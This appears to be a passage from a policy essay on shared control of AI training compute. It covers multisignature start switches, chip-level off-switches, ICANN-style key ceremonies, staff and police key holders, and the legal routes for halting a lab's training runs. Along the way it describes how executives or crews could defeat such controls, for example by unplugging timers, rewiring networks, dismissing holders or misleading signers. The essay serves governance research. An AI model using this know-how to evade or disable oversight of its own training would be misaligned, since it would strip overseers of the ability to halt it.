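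Emergency stops need a different calculation. If any one of the seven holders can stop the machines, and each has a 2% chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, the chance of at least one false stop is 1 − 0.98⁷, or 13.2%. If two must act together, the chance falls below 0.8%, even if any two mistakes in the same year count as a joint one. But requiring two holders also makes it more likely that a real breach won't lead to a stop. If each holder had a 50% chance of noticing a breach, at least one would notice 99.2% of the time and at least two 93.8% of the time. One solution could be to let a single holder pause the machines for a day or two, and require more holders to extend the pause.

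### Votes and vetoes over training runs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing a metaphorical "start switch" for AI among several parties, or giving it to a third party, so that no one actor could start a large training run or a large job using finished models alone. The parties would cast digital votes and vetoes, and modified chips would use multisignature cryptography to start a job only once every party had signed it. Within one country, the signers might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body.

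They write for policymakers, among whom they include decision-makers at AI companies, and mostly have public rules in mind. A lab that used the same system to enforce its own promise would have to choose the signers itself, and its leaders would be tempted to choose agreeable ones.

Sastry and colleagues call the proposal speculative and say it may be justified only in extreme scenarios. They would want ordinary inspection and legal penalties alongside it. Nobody has shown that hardware of this kind works or withstands attack, and any addition to a chip may give attackers a new way in. The paper has authors from OpenAI and several universities, not all of whom endorse every claim in it.

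Their main political worry is that dividing the switch gives each party with a veto great power over technical progress, even though it makes it harder for one actor to take an enormous risk on everyone else's behalf. They point out that well-meant vetoes have sometimes blocked progress towards the goals they were supposed to serve. The problem is especially serious when every party must sign, as in the 7-of-7 rule above.

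Secrecy is also a concern. Signers have to know enough about a training run to judge it, but the details may be among the lab's most valuable secrets, so the lab would have to decide very carefully what to share. Zero-knowledge proofs might help. These cryptographic methods prove that a statement is true, for instance that a run stays under some limit, without revealing anything else. Until such proofs are practical for training runs, the signers would probably have to rely on the lab's own summary. If the summary misled one signer, it would probably mislead the others too, and their votes would no longer be independent.

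Sastry and colleagues cite as a precedent permissive action links, the locks that require several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon. The comparison suggests that people can build such locks and live with them. But a lock on a data centre would be more disruptive, even when everyone behaves well. A warhead sits idle almost all the time, whereas a data centre earns money only while it runs, so its owners would lose revenue with every delay.

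### Locks built into the chips

A signature offers no protection if the lab can tell its machines to ignore it. Petrie and colleagues try to solve this with a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, is sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second computer called a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can check it against a set of rules and block it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys inside and could also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

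One use of flexHEG, the binding commitment, comes very close to a lab's promise. The owner of the chips voluntarily puts them under a rule for a fixed period and can't remove it until the period ends, and other people can verify that the rule is in force. An owner who wants to reassure others would renew the commitment well before it expired, so a failure to renew would serve as a warning. With such a rule, the promise doesn't depend on people outside the lab being alert, well informed and willing to act.

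The processor can enforce only what it can measure, such as a limit on the total computation that goes into a model. But a promise to stop if a model proves dangerous depends on judgement, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that many safety properties can be defined precisely enough for a chip to check, at least at first. Human holders would have to make these decisions by granting or refusing an operating licence, a time-limited permission that the chips need for certain work. The licence could require signatures from a majority of a group or from all its members. Petrie and colleagues have governments in mind, but the cryptography would work the same way for a lab's holders.

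When a licence lapses, the chips could fall back on a basic set of rules that always allows small clusters or particular approved models, instead of shutting down. If the holders refused to renew a lab's licence, the lab could then keep serving existing models to its customers while its large training runs stopped. This would make refusal much less disruptive, so holders would presumably be more willing to refuse.

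Someone must also be able to fix the guarantee processor's software, and those fixes could change the rules it enforces. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might block the chip unless its owner installs an update regularly, such as every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then block the chips by refusing to sign, even if no one meant to give them that power. If the lab's leadership could sign updates alone, it could undo the commitment.

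Petrie's embedded off-switch is a narrower design. It spreads thousands of tiny security circuits through the chip, each controlling an essential operation. When the chip powers on, every circuit has a usage allowance of zero. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to the approver, who returns a signed licence valid only for that number. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls with each operation. While the allowance is zero, the circuit blocks the operation it controls.

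The random number is new each time, so an old licence is useless. The chip contains only a public key, so nobody can obtain the signing key by taking the chip apart. To use the chip without permission, a thief would have to disable most of the security circuits without damaging the working circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 security circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100.

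If the authorisers lose every copy of the keys that sign the licences, the chips stop for good, and if someone steals a copy, the thief can approve anything. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places to guard against loss, and requiring a quorum of independent parties to guard against theft. Secret sharing fits this problem well because each place can keep a share of the key that is useless by itself.

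O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe licensing more generally as combining a licence, a meter that counts the work done under it, and a restriction that takes effect when the licence runs out. The meter could count clock cycles, energy or data moved to memory, and many modern chips already track such quantities. Intel On Demand, a commercial precedent, requires customers to buy a licence to unlock some of a chip's functions. But O'Gara and colleagues consider it an open question how several parties should issue licences jointly, which is the part a shared arrangement needs most.

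### What exists now, and what locks and guards can do

In April 2026 no chip seems to have had either of these designs built in. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the published literature and rated 20 ways to govern compute by how close they are to working. Several of them bear on shared control:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visit a data centre | Deployable now |
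| A cloud company suspends or limits a customer's access | Deployable now |
| Equipment outside the chips limits how many can work together | Near-term |
| Off-switches or usage meters inside the chips | Needs research and development |
| Several parties sign cryptographically before a training run can start | Speculative, with no prototype |

Joint approval has a low rating because, although threshold cryptography is decades old, no system yet applies it to thousands of chips whose owner may want to bypass it. Ansari lists unsettled questions, such as who manages the keys, who picks the signers, and what happens when a signer doesn't respond.

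Controls inside the chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread, according to an earlier estimate that Ansari repeats. Counting from April 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. A single lab wouldn't have to wait for the whole industry, and Google, which designs its own TPUs, might manage it sooner than a lab that buys from Nvidia. But earlier timelines have been too optimistic. A 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, aimed for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, and Ansari found that nobody had yet fabricated the flexHEG or embedded off-switch designs or tested them against physical attack. Ansari's findings are one person's judgements from public documents, and chip companies may have got further in private.

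Ansari also concludes that hardware changes are effectively unavailable to companies that regulate themselves. This is a serious obstacle to a voluntary arrangement, because a lab that rents most of its machines can't simply have a new kind of chip made. It would have to start with whatever it can attach to the chips it already uses.

Petrie and colleagues expect early systems to rely heavily on locks, tamper-evident seals, sensors and security cameras. A lab could probably build a crude version of shared control from these. For example, it could use a locked cabinet to house the network equipment that joins its chips into one large cluster. A timer would cut the connections between chips, stopping large training runs, unless five of seven holders signed a renewal each week. The timer would also have to cut the connections if it lost power, or leadership could defeat it by unplugging it.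 Guards from two different employers could watch the cabinet, and the holders could watch the guards on camera.

A determined crew could still break into the cabinet and rewire the network, but they would need time and people, and they would leave visible damage. Ansari argues that this protection can be enough, and that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident because making it impossible isn't realistic. A seal that someone checks every day would do little to stop a breach from succeeding, but it could make outsiders much more likely to hear of it in time. It wouldn't help with machines that the lab had left outside the scheme.

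### The keys to the internet's root zone

Outsiders already share control of the root key for the Domain Name System, the directory computers use to find websites. The directory's top level is called the root zone. ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates the system, explains in *Inside the Room* that the root key signs a second key, which signs the data in the root zone. These signatures let devices check that an entry is authentic. If the chain of signatures broke, someone could send users to malicious sites without their noticing.

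IANA is the part of ICANN that looks after the root key, through an affiliate called PTI. Under its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), staff can activate a device that contains a working root key only with three of seven Crypto Officers. The officers must come from separate organisations, and none may have ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that prepares the keys for signing. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, they are volunteers from the internet community, and their home countries include Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic and the United States.

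The threshold scheme includes a two-person rule. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) requires two different keys to open each deposit box and bars a ceremony's administrator from entering the ceremony room or the safe room alone. The root key is kept in tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone interferes with them, as one of the outside representatives explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). ICANN publishes its practices in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS* (2024).

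Verisign prepares the list of keys to be signed a month or two before each ceremony, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). Staff from ICANN and Verisign then meet the outside representatives and external auditors, and everyone watches the signing. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, a Crypto Officer reports that the 57th ceremony, in April 2025, was the first in two years without a departure from the script. The earlier signings still went ahead, presumably because the procedure allows for small mishaps.

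So an organisation can give unpaid outsiders real control over something essential and keep the arrangement going for dozens of ceremonies. But ICANN needs only three of the seven officers to produce a signature, so five would have to refuse or fail to appear to block one. That low threshold suits a directory that must never stop, where the main fear is that a few insiders will misuse the key. A lab that wanted two or three worried holders to be able to halt a training run would need a higher threshold.

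ICANN's officers also have an easier job than a lab's key holders would. They approve much the same operation every time, and the people in the room can check the file against a published procedure. A lab's key holders might have to decide whether an ambiguous test result had triggered a promise to stop, while executives told them that a rival was about to take the lead. ICANN has no comparable reason to want a signature that its officers would refuse, so its record is weak evidence about how well such a scheme would work if the lab itself tried to get round it.

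The ceremonies are also too infrequent for a lab to copy. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that they usually take place four times a year, and that at each one the officers sign keys for a three-month period starting some weeks later. On 16 July 2025, they signed the keys for October to December. If they had all gone on strike the next day, the root zone would still have had valid keys until the end of the year, more than five months later. That margin protects the internet if a flight is cancelled or a lock breaks, but a lab could start and finish a 90-day training run within it. Weekly approvals would be often enough, but the holders could hardly fly in every week, so they would have to sign from home, without the witnesses and auditors who make ICANN's ceremonies easy to trust.

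## Can groups of staff hold the control?

A lab that needed fresh approval every week would want key holders who understand training runs, can respond within hours and hear quickly when something has gone wrong. Its own employees meet these requirements best. But leadership hires and pays them and can dismiss them, so giving employees the keys doesn't automatically put the keys outside leadership's control.

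Executives can't carry out a large training run by themselves. Engineers write the code, start the job and watch it for weeks or months, while others test the model. To keep an override secret, executives would have to hide it from many of these people or persuade them to say nothing. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would let even junior technical staff start a pause, because they may be the first to learn of an imminent threat. Many employees can already access the weights, so giving one of them a key adds less risk of theft than giving it to an outsider.

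Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist, makes a broader case for the power of AI researchers. An AI technologist told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and labs were paying standout researchers $5 million a year or more. The author thinks these employees have less ego at stake than executives and less incentive to maximise the share price above all else. They also know which fixes might help and which would backfire. Still, the author concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a model's release alone.

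The essay describes influence that employees get from threatening to leave, which works only if enough of them join in. A key would let a handful of employees stop a run the same day.

### Four ways to choose the holders

A lab could give keys to the staff at each data centre, to its safety team, to a panel that employees elect, or to a panel chosen by lottery.

| Holders | Who appoints and removes them | What they need to know to judge a breach | What they would do |
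|---|---|---|---|
| Site crew | Whoever operates the site, often a cloud company | Whether a valid approval has arrived on time | Open the breakers or disconnect the links between chips |
| Safety team | The lab's executives, unless the rules say otherwise | The raw test results and the exact wording of the promise | Refuse to sign the next approval |
| Elected panel | Employees, who can also recall them | The same, with help from the people who ran the tests | Vote, and refuse to sign if too few agree |
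| Panel drawn by lot | A lottery; their terms end on a fixed date | The same, plus enough training to follow the discussion | Vote, and refuse to sign if too few agree |

The data center crew can act fastest but probably knows least about the models. On a rented site, the technicians work for the cloud company or its contractors, so the lab's executives can't dismiss them, although their employer can. They wouldn't normally see the lab's test results, and teaching every night shift to interpret them wouldn't be feasible. Their instructions would have to be mechanical, such as disconnecting the training hall if no approval with enough valid signatures has arrived by noon on Monday. The crew could then carry out other people's refusal without judging the breach itself. The lab would need such a crew at every covered site, because closing one site may only slow a run.

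A safety team knows the most about the tests, but it is usually the least independent of the four. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) examined OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed evidence of dangerous capabilities and decided whether to send cases to leadership and the board. The chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board, membership rotated yearly, and OpenAI's published framework gave them no protection against removal. The board oversaw the chief executive but relied for information on a group the chief executive had chosen.

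Caputo's remedies come from American independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms. He would have the board ratify appointments to the team, protect the team's members from removal, and set aside funding that doesn't depend on the company's growth. These measures would help against a chief executive who acted alone, but much less if the board agreed to break the promise too, because the board would still control the appointments.

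Staff could elect the people who hold the control. The Brookings essay suggests that researchers could press for an elected representative on the board, or for works councils, the bodies through which employees in some countries advise management. In Germany, an employer can generally dismiss a works council member only for serious cause, and needs the council's consent or a court order. A lab could write similar protection for elected staff into its contracts. It would still have to decide who votes. Recruiters and salespeople have as much to lose from a catastrophe as researchers do, but they may find it harder to tell which candidates understand the safety tests. Employees might also prefer a candidate who promised to protect the value of their shares to one who promised to enforce the commitments strictly.

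If a lottery picks the panel, leadership can't fill it with friends, and nobody can campaign for a seat. Someone outside leadership has to run the draw, or executives could repeat it until they liked the result. But a random panel will be about as willing to refuse as the staff in general. Under a 5-of-7 rule, three refusals stop the machines. If 10% of employees would refuse a wrongful request under pressure, a random panel has only a 2.6% chance of including at least three of them. For a 90% chance of at least three, about 60% of employees would have to be willing to refuse. An election or a careful appointment could do better if the people most willing to refuse came forward and their colleagues wanted them on the panel.

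A lab could also combine these groups. The safety team might present the evidence, a panel might decide whether to sign an approval, and the crews might disconnect any site without a valid one. Leadership would then have to overcome several groups with different employers.

### OpenAI's staff in November 2023

The best-known use of collective staff power at a frontier lab favoured the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the next five days. By 18 November, sources were telling reporters that the board wanted Altman back because of pressure from investors and employees. On 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new AI lab there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees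 signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them.

The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives a higher count, 747 of 770, by the end of that Monday. On either count, at least 95% of the staff signed. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him was on the new board.

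The employees defeated the board without interfering with any computers, which is strong evidence of their collective power. But the board was supposed to be able to overrule the chief executive for the sake of OpenAI's mission. If the staff had held keys to the data centres that week, they would presumably have used them to get Altman back. Staff who are loyal to a leader could be worse than useless for enforcing a promise that the leader wants to break.

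The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at 86 billion dollars, Fortune (2023) reported. The employees had not yet been paid, and the deal would almost certainly have fallen through without him. In a 2026 trial, OpenAI's Joshua Achiam acknowledged that his stake in the company was worth more than 10 million dollars, according to The American Bazaar (2026). If a halt cut a lab's value by a fifth, a key holder with 10 million dollars in shares would lose 2 million by enforcing the promise. The lab could buy key holders' shares for a fixed sum before they received their keys. That would remove their direct loss, but their friends and colleagues would still own shares.

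Friends and colleagues can influence these decisions because staff sign letters, and would refuse approvals, in front of one another. According to a Business Insider report relayed by Wccftech, current and former OpenAI employees described the threat to join Microsoft as a bluff, and some said they had felt pressure to sign the letter. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many employees wanted Altman back and how many were afraid to be among the few who hadn't signed.

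Ilya Sutskever's change of mind is perhaps the most worrying part for anyone designing a panel. He was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who removed Altman, but three days later he signed the letter demanding Altman's return. He testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). He hadn't joined in removing Altman on a whim, as he had written the board a memo setting out his concerns about Altman's honesty. A holder who refused to approve a training run would probably also hear from colleagues and investors that the company would be destroyed, and after a few days might believe it.

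### Pacing the Frontier

In "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement, employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI research. They warned that such research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. More than 1,100 had signed the statement by the end of 28 July, the day it appeared, and the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported it, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

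The workers did not ask any company to slow down now. A policy expert who had talked to many of them told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they wanted the option of a pause, with support from a third party when the time came, rather than a pause itself.

The signers weren't acting against their leaders, either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, nearly a quarter of the entries were anonymous (267 of 1,134) in a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). These signers may have had various reasons, but if people hesitate to put their names to a statement that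 their employer supports, some would surely hesitate to be known as the person who stopped a training run.

This may be a reason to keep the holders' votes secret. With some threshold signature schemes, an outsider can check that enough holders signed without learning which ones. Secrecy would protect a holder who refused, but it would also protect one who gave in to leadership or took a bribe.

The share of staff who signed was much smaller than in 2023. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a calculation from the evening of the first day, which compared the signatures with each company's headcount on LinkedIn:

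| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The headcounts are rough, and these figures probably understate support for the statement, because many employees may not have seen the text by then and the organisers seem to have focused on senior people. Still, the figures give no reason to think that a random panel would include many people eager to slow their company down.

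The signers' views on slowing down are a greater difficulty for shared control. They wrote that every company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the signers, added that since nobody was willing to stop alone, everyone had to coordinate. An employee who thinks a single company can't usefully stop alone might not enforce a promise to do so. The lab could choose holders who had accepted that specific promise, or it could promise to stop only if its rivals did. In the second case, the holders would also have to judge what the rivals were doing, which they would know much less about than their own company.

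The two episodes show that employees can organise quickly, that nearly all of them will threaten to leave in some circumstances, and that over a thousand will publicly support the option of slowing down. Neither tested whether a few employees would use a switch. In 2023 the staff threatened to do something legal, almost all their colleagues joined them, and they apparently had other jobs waiting. In 2026 the signers asked somebody else to act. A holder of the switch would have to stop colleagues' work with the support of perhaps two other people, against the wishes of the executives who decide on promotions.

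### Changing who the staff are

Leadership could overcome staff resistance by hiring people who are more likely to agree with it. The Brookings essay mentions an urge at some labs to hire only "true believers", who will be less critical. Selective hiring would gradually change both the voters in an election and the pool for a lottery, without anybody breaking a rule. OpenAI's growth shows how fast this could happen. If it had 770 employees in November 2023 and about 10,500 in July 2026, the people who were there in 2023 can make up at most about 7% of its staff now. Its executives have had the chance to influence the hiring of nearly everyone else.

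They could also dismiss the holders or make them want to leave. Caputo writes that in the year after OpenAI replaced its board, almost half of its AI safety researchers left and the company largely dismantled their teams. A technician whose only power is access to a breaker would be even easier to remove, since the company that runs the site can cancel the technician's pass in minutes.

A requirement for consent holds up better against dismissal. Because a vacant seat on the panel counts as a refusal, leadership gains from dismissing a holder only if it can fill the seat with someone more agreeable. The rules could therefore let a dismissed holder keep signing for several months and require the remaining holders' approval for any replacement. The former employee would need continued access to the test results, and the lab's security staff would have good reason to dislike that.

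AI could also weaken staff's power by replacing them. Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic's own research, Claude was writing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase by June 2026. A threat to resign becomes weaker as a lab needs fewer people, so in a few years a walkout like the one OpenAI's employees threatened might not worry a board much. A key keeps its force because the machines require the holder's signature whether or not the lab needs the holder's work, so keys become more attractive than resignation threats as automation advances. But if AI agents ran most of a training run, fewer employees would be in a position to notice a breach, and the key holders might end up judging the run from reports written by the lab's own models.

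### What the law allows an employee to do

An employee who stops the machines without permission is interfering with someone else's property. In the United States, the employer could ordinarily dismiss that person at once, and the owner of the machines could sue for the losses, which might be enormous. The employee could also go to prison, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, and damage includes making a system unavailable.

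Staff who have authorised access to a system can still be convicted of damaging it. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, an IT worker who had deleted files and sabotaged systems before leaving his job. He argued that his job gave him permission to delete files and change settings, but the court held that this permission didn't cover the damage he did. A safety researcher with better motives would face much the same legal problem, though a jury might be more sympathetic.

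Acting as a group doesn't solve the problem. American labour law protects many employees who strike, but in *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939) the Supreme Court held that a company could dismiss workers who had occupied its buildings during a dispute. The Court confirmed in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980) that employees may also refuse a task if they reasonably fear it will kill or seriously injure them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* discusses that case and notes that such a right would let a person refuse their own work but not halt the whole project. It would also be hard to show that a training run endangers an engineer in the way a faulty scaffold endangers a builder.

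Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who pass on information. One federal law covers employees of government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". *Safety Features* points out that such a danger could be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree about how large the risks are and when they will arrive. It mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

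California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is closer to the situation in a lab. Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and the developer may not punish them for it. That protection covers reporting, but the law doesn't authorise employees to turn anything off. The lab can keep training while officials read the report.

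Contracts can weaken or strengthen an employee's position. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies, The Hill reported. To protect staff who hold the control, the lab would have to put their power to stop or refuse in writing before any dispute, and specify which machines it covers and when they may use it. If the lab rents the machines, the cloud company would have to sign too, because the lab can't authorise someone to switch off property it doesn't own.

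The contract should also cover honest mistakes. If holders were protected only when they turned out to be right, they would have a strong reason never to act. The lab could promise not to punish or sue anyone who used the power in good faith, and put money for lawyers in an account that it couldn't empty. A holder who went beyond the agreed power would lose that protection. But when an employer breaks a contract, American courts usually award money and rarely order the employer to take the person back, so a dismissed holder might win a large sum two years after the training run had finished. That is another reason for a holder's key to keep working after the job ends.

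### Two published designs for staff oversight

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* gives the more detailed plan for stopping machines. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run by going to a point of contact. No one else would be needed to carry out the order. More senior employees would take turns as the point of contact and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

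The employee would then have to justify the halt, perhaps by writing a report for the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The technical teams would have to present evidence that resuming was safe before the board made the final decision to resume or extend the pause.

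The plan borrows from factories such as Toyota's, where anyone on a production line can pull a cord to stop it if they suspect a safety or quality problem. Construction and manufacturing firms often have "stop work" programmes that let employees refuse to work in hazardous conditions without fear of retaliation. But factory managers generally want to hear about problems such as a loose bolt, so they have much less reason to resent the person who pulls the cord than a lab's executives would have to resent an employee who stopped their most valuable project.

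An employee could also sabotage a run by halting it for a foreign government or out of spite and calling it a safety concern. *Safety Features* considers letting staff only request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would have to review quickly. It prefers immediate halts as the more cautious policy, because a dangerous model might leave very little time to act, and relies on the senior approval requirement to keep a malicious halt short.

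That safeguard also limits how well the plan could bind a lab to its promise, because a board that wanted to break the promise could end the pause within hours. Employees would make the override much harder to hide, at least inside the company, but they couldn't prevent it. For the pause to bind the board, the lab would have to let a staff panel or some other party extend it against the board's wishes. The lab would also have to protect the point of contact from the board, or one frightened manager could block every request.

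The other design is a draft framework by a former Google DeepMind employee, which no company appears to have adopted. It would create a body to review an AI company's contracts with military, intelligence and police agencies. The chief scientist would appoint its seven members, at least four of them from AI research, to staggered two-year terms. They would check contracts against two rules, one requiring human control over the use of force and the other banning untargeted profiling. They would check sensitive contracts before the company signed them, taking at most 20 business days once the paperwork was complete.

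The body could find that a contract broke the rules, but couldn't block it. The chief scientist or chief executive could go ahead with the contract after giving a written explanation. If most members still disagreed, the company would count the decision as an override in a yearly report to all its AI employees. Leadership could abolish the body only with 30 days' notice, and would have to tell those employees about any unresolved findings. An employee who learned that leadership had overridden a finding on their project could refuse to keep working on it.

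The draft gives the body this weaker role partly to make the framework acceptable to people in the company who would oppose it. A body like this could make overrides on training runs more visible and more embarrassing, but leadership could still go through with them. A yearly report would also come too late for a run that lasts 90 days, and outsiders would learn of the override only if an employee told them. A lab that used the idea would need to announce overrides to outsiders as well as staff within a day or so.

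The review body would have one real veto. On sensitive government work, the company would need its approval to remove the monitoring tools or the tools for suspending a customer's access. A lab that wasn't ready to let employees stop its training runs could start by giving a group of staff a similar veto over its own compute. Executives would still decide what to train, but they would need the group's approval to switch off the logs and alarms.

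## Can the police or another authority of the host country hold it?

A lab's executives can dismiss the engineers who hold its keys, but not the police. Officers are also used to entering buildings against the owner's wishes, and few security guards would try to stop them. The difficulty is mostly legal, because police enforce statutes and court orders, not a lab's safety policy.

The police can't enforce a company's promise to pause until somebody turns it into a legal obligation that public officials may enforce. If an engineer told the local police that the company had just broken its promise, the officers would have no grounds to enter the data centre, because breaking a company policy isn't a crime. If they went in and opened the breakers anyway, they would be breaking the law, and the owner of the machines could sue them.

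### Making the promise enforceable

A legislature could do this with a statute. California's SB 53 goes part of the way, because it requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If an employee reports a breach, the state's attorney general can investigate and sue, and a court can impose a penalty of up to 1 million dollars per violation. This process could take months or years, and none of its steps switches off a machine. The maximum penalty is also one ten-thousandth of the 10 billion dollars that a breach was worth in the earlier example. The developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

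The European Union's AI Act gives officials more direct powers. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But these powers apply to what the developer puts on the market. To stop a training run in time, a regulator would need an emergency power over the computing itself. The regulator would receive a report, demand the test results within hours, order the operator to stop, and call the police only if the operator refused. A regulator that already knew the model might do all this in a day or two.

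A licence condition can create the same power without a new offence. Every site licence from Britain's nuclear regulator requires the operator to shut down any plant or process when the regulator directs, and to get the regulator's consent before restarting it. A similar condition in a data centre licence would let a regulator shut the data centre down and refuse to let it restart. The nuclear regulator also employs its own specialists, so it doesn't have to rely on the operator to tell it whether a reactor is safe.

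The permits that data centres need today couldn't easily carry such a condition. In England, a condition on planning permission has to serve a planning purpose and relate to the development, and a limit on an AI model's capabilities would probably fail that test. So a legislature would have to create the licence first. The lab's leadership couldn't then amend it alone, but the government could. Every other licensed lab would probably lobby for weaker conditions.

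A court order agreed in advance wouldn't need new legislation, but an American lab couldn't simply ask a judge to bind it. In *Firefighters v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a consent decree, a settlement that a court turns into an order, must resolve a real dispute within the court's jurisdiction. A consumer protection agency might create such a dispute by suing the lab for advertising a safety commitment that it was free to drop. They could then settle on a decree that named the condition for stopping and an evaluator to decide whether the lab had met it.

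If the evaluator found that it had, the agency would take the finding to the judge. In an emergency, an American federal judge can order a party to stop the same day, sometimes before hearing its side, though such an order normally lapses after 14 days. If the executives ignored it, the judge could hold them in contempt, or appoint someone else to switch the machines off and send marshals to get that person through the gate. The process might take between a day and a week. It would take much longer if the decree hadn't named an evaluator, because each side would bring its own experts and the judge would have to choose between them.

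A decree isn't permanent either. Courts can loosen one when circumstances have changed significantly, and a lab would surely argue that a rival's progress was such a change. The agency could join the lab in asking the judge to end the decree, so the strength of the promise would depend partly on who ran the agency.

The lab could contract with a public body to take custody of a key or part of the premises. Police forces already sell some services like this to private clients. English football clubs, for example, pay for officers inside their grounds. A force could keep one of the two keys to a cabinet of network equipment, or a technical agency could hold a share of the key that signs weekly approvals. Nobody would have to prove a breach, because the agency wouldn't sign if the evaluator's certificate hadn't arrived by the deadline, and the machines would stop when the current approval ran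 out.

A public body can do only what the law allows, and it generally can't sign away discretion that a statute gives it. A contract in which the police promised never to release a key, whatever the government decided, might therefore be void. The lab and the public body could also agree to cancel the contract, unless it gave someone else a right to object.

The times in this comparison are rough guesses, and they start when somebody reports the breach.

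| Route | Who judges the breach | Who stops the machines | Time to a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute with penalties only | Prosecutors, then a court | Nobody | No shutdown |
| Statute or licence with an emergency power | The regulator's technical staff | The operator, or the police if it refuses | A day or two; weeks if the regulator doesn't know the model |
| Court order agreed in advance | An evaluator named in the order | The lab, or someone the court appoints | A day to a week |
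| Contract for custody of a key | An evaluator named in the contract | Nobody has to; the approval runs out | Up to the length of the current approval |

Under all of these arrangements, someone other than a police officer has to decide whether a model has passed a danger threshold. The officer, like a site crew, needs an instruction that takes no expertise to follow. Each arrangement therefore depends on trusting whoever judges the model, which could be a government laboratory or a private inspector.

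### When the enforcer is the lab's own government

Most frontier compute is in the lab's home country, so the host country's authorities are also the lab's own. A county sheriff could hold a key to a site, but the site may be one of the county's largest taxpayers, and a sheriff has nobody on staff who could interpret a safety evaluation. Federal agencies have more expertise and depend less on any one company, but they answer to a president whose AI policy may affect whether they enforce the lab's commitments.

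The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the best evidence so far of how such a government behaves. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order on 12 June required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody.

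The government therefore caused the suspension, although it had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The law firm knows of no earlier case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model.

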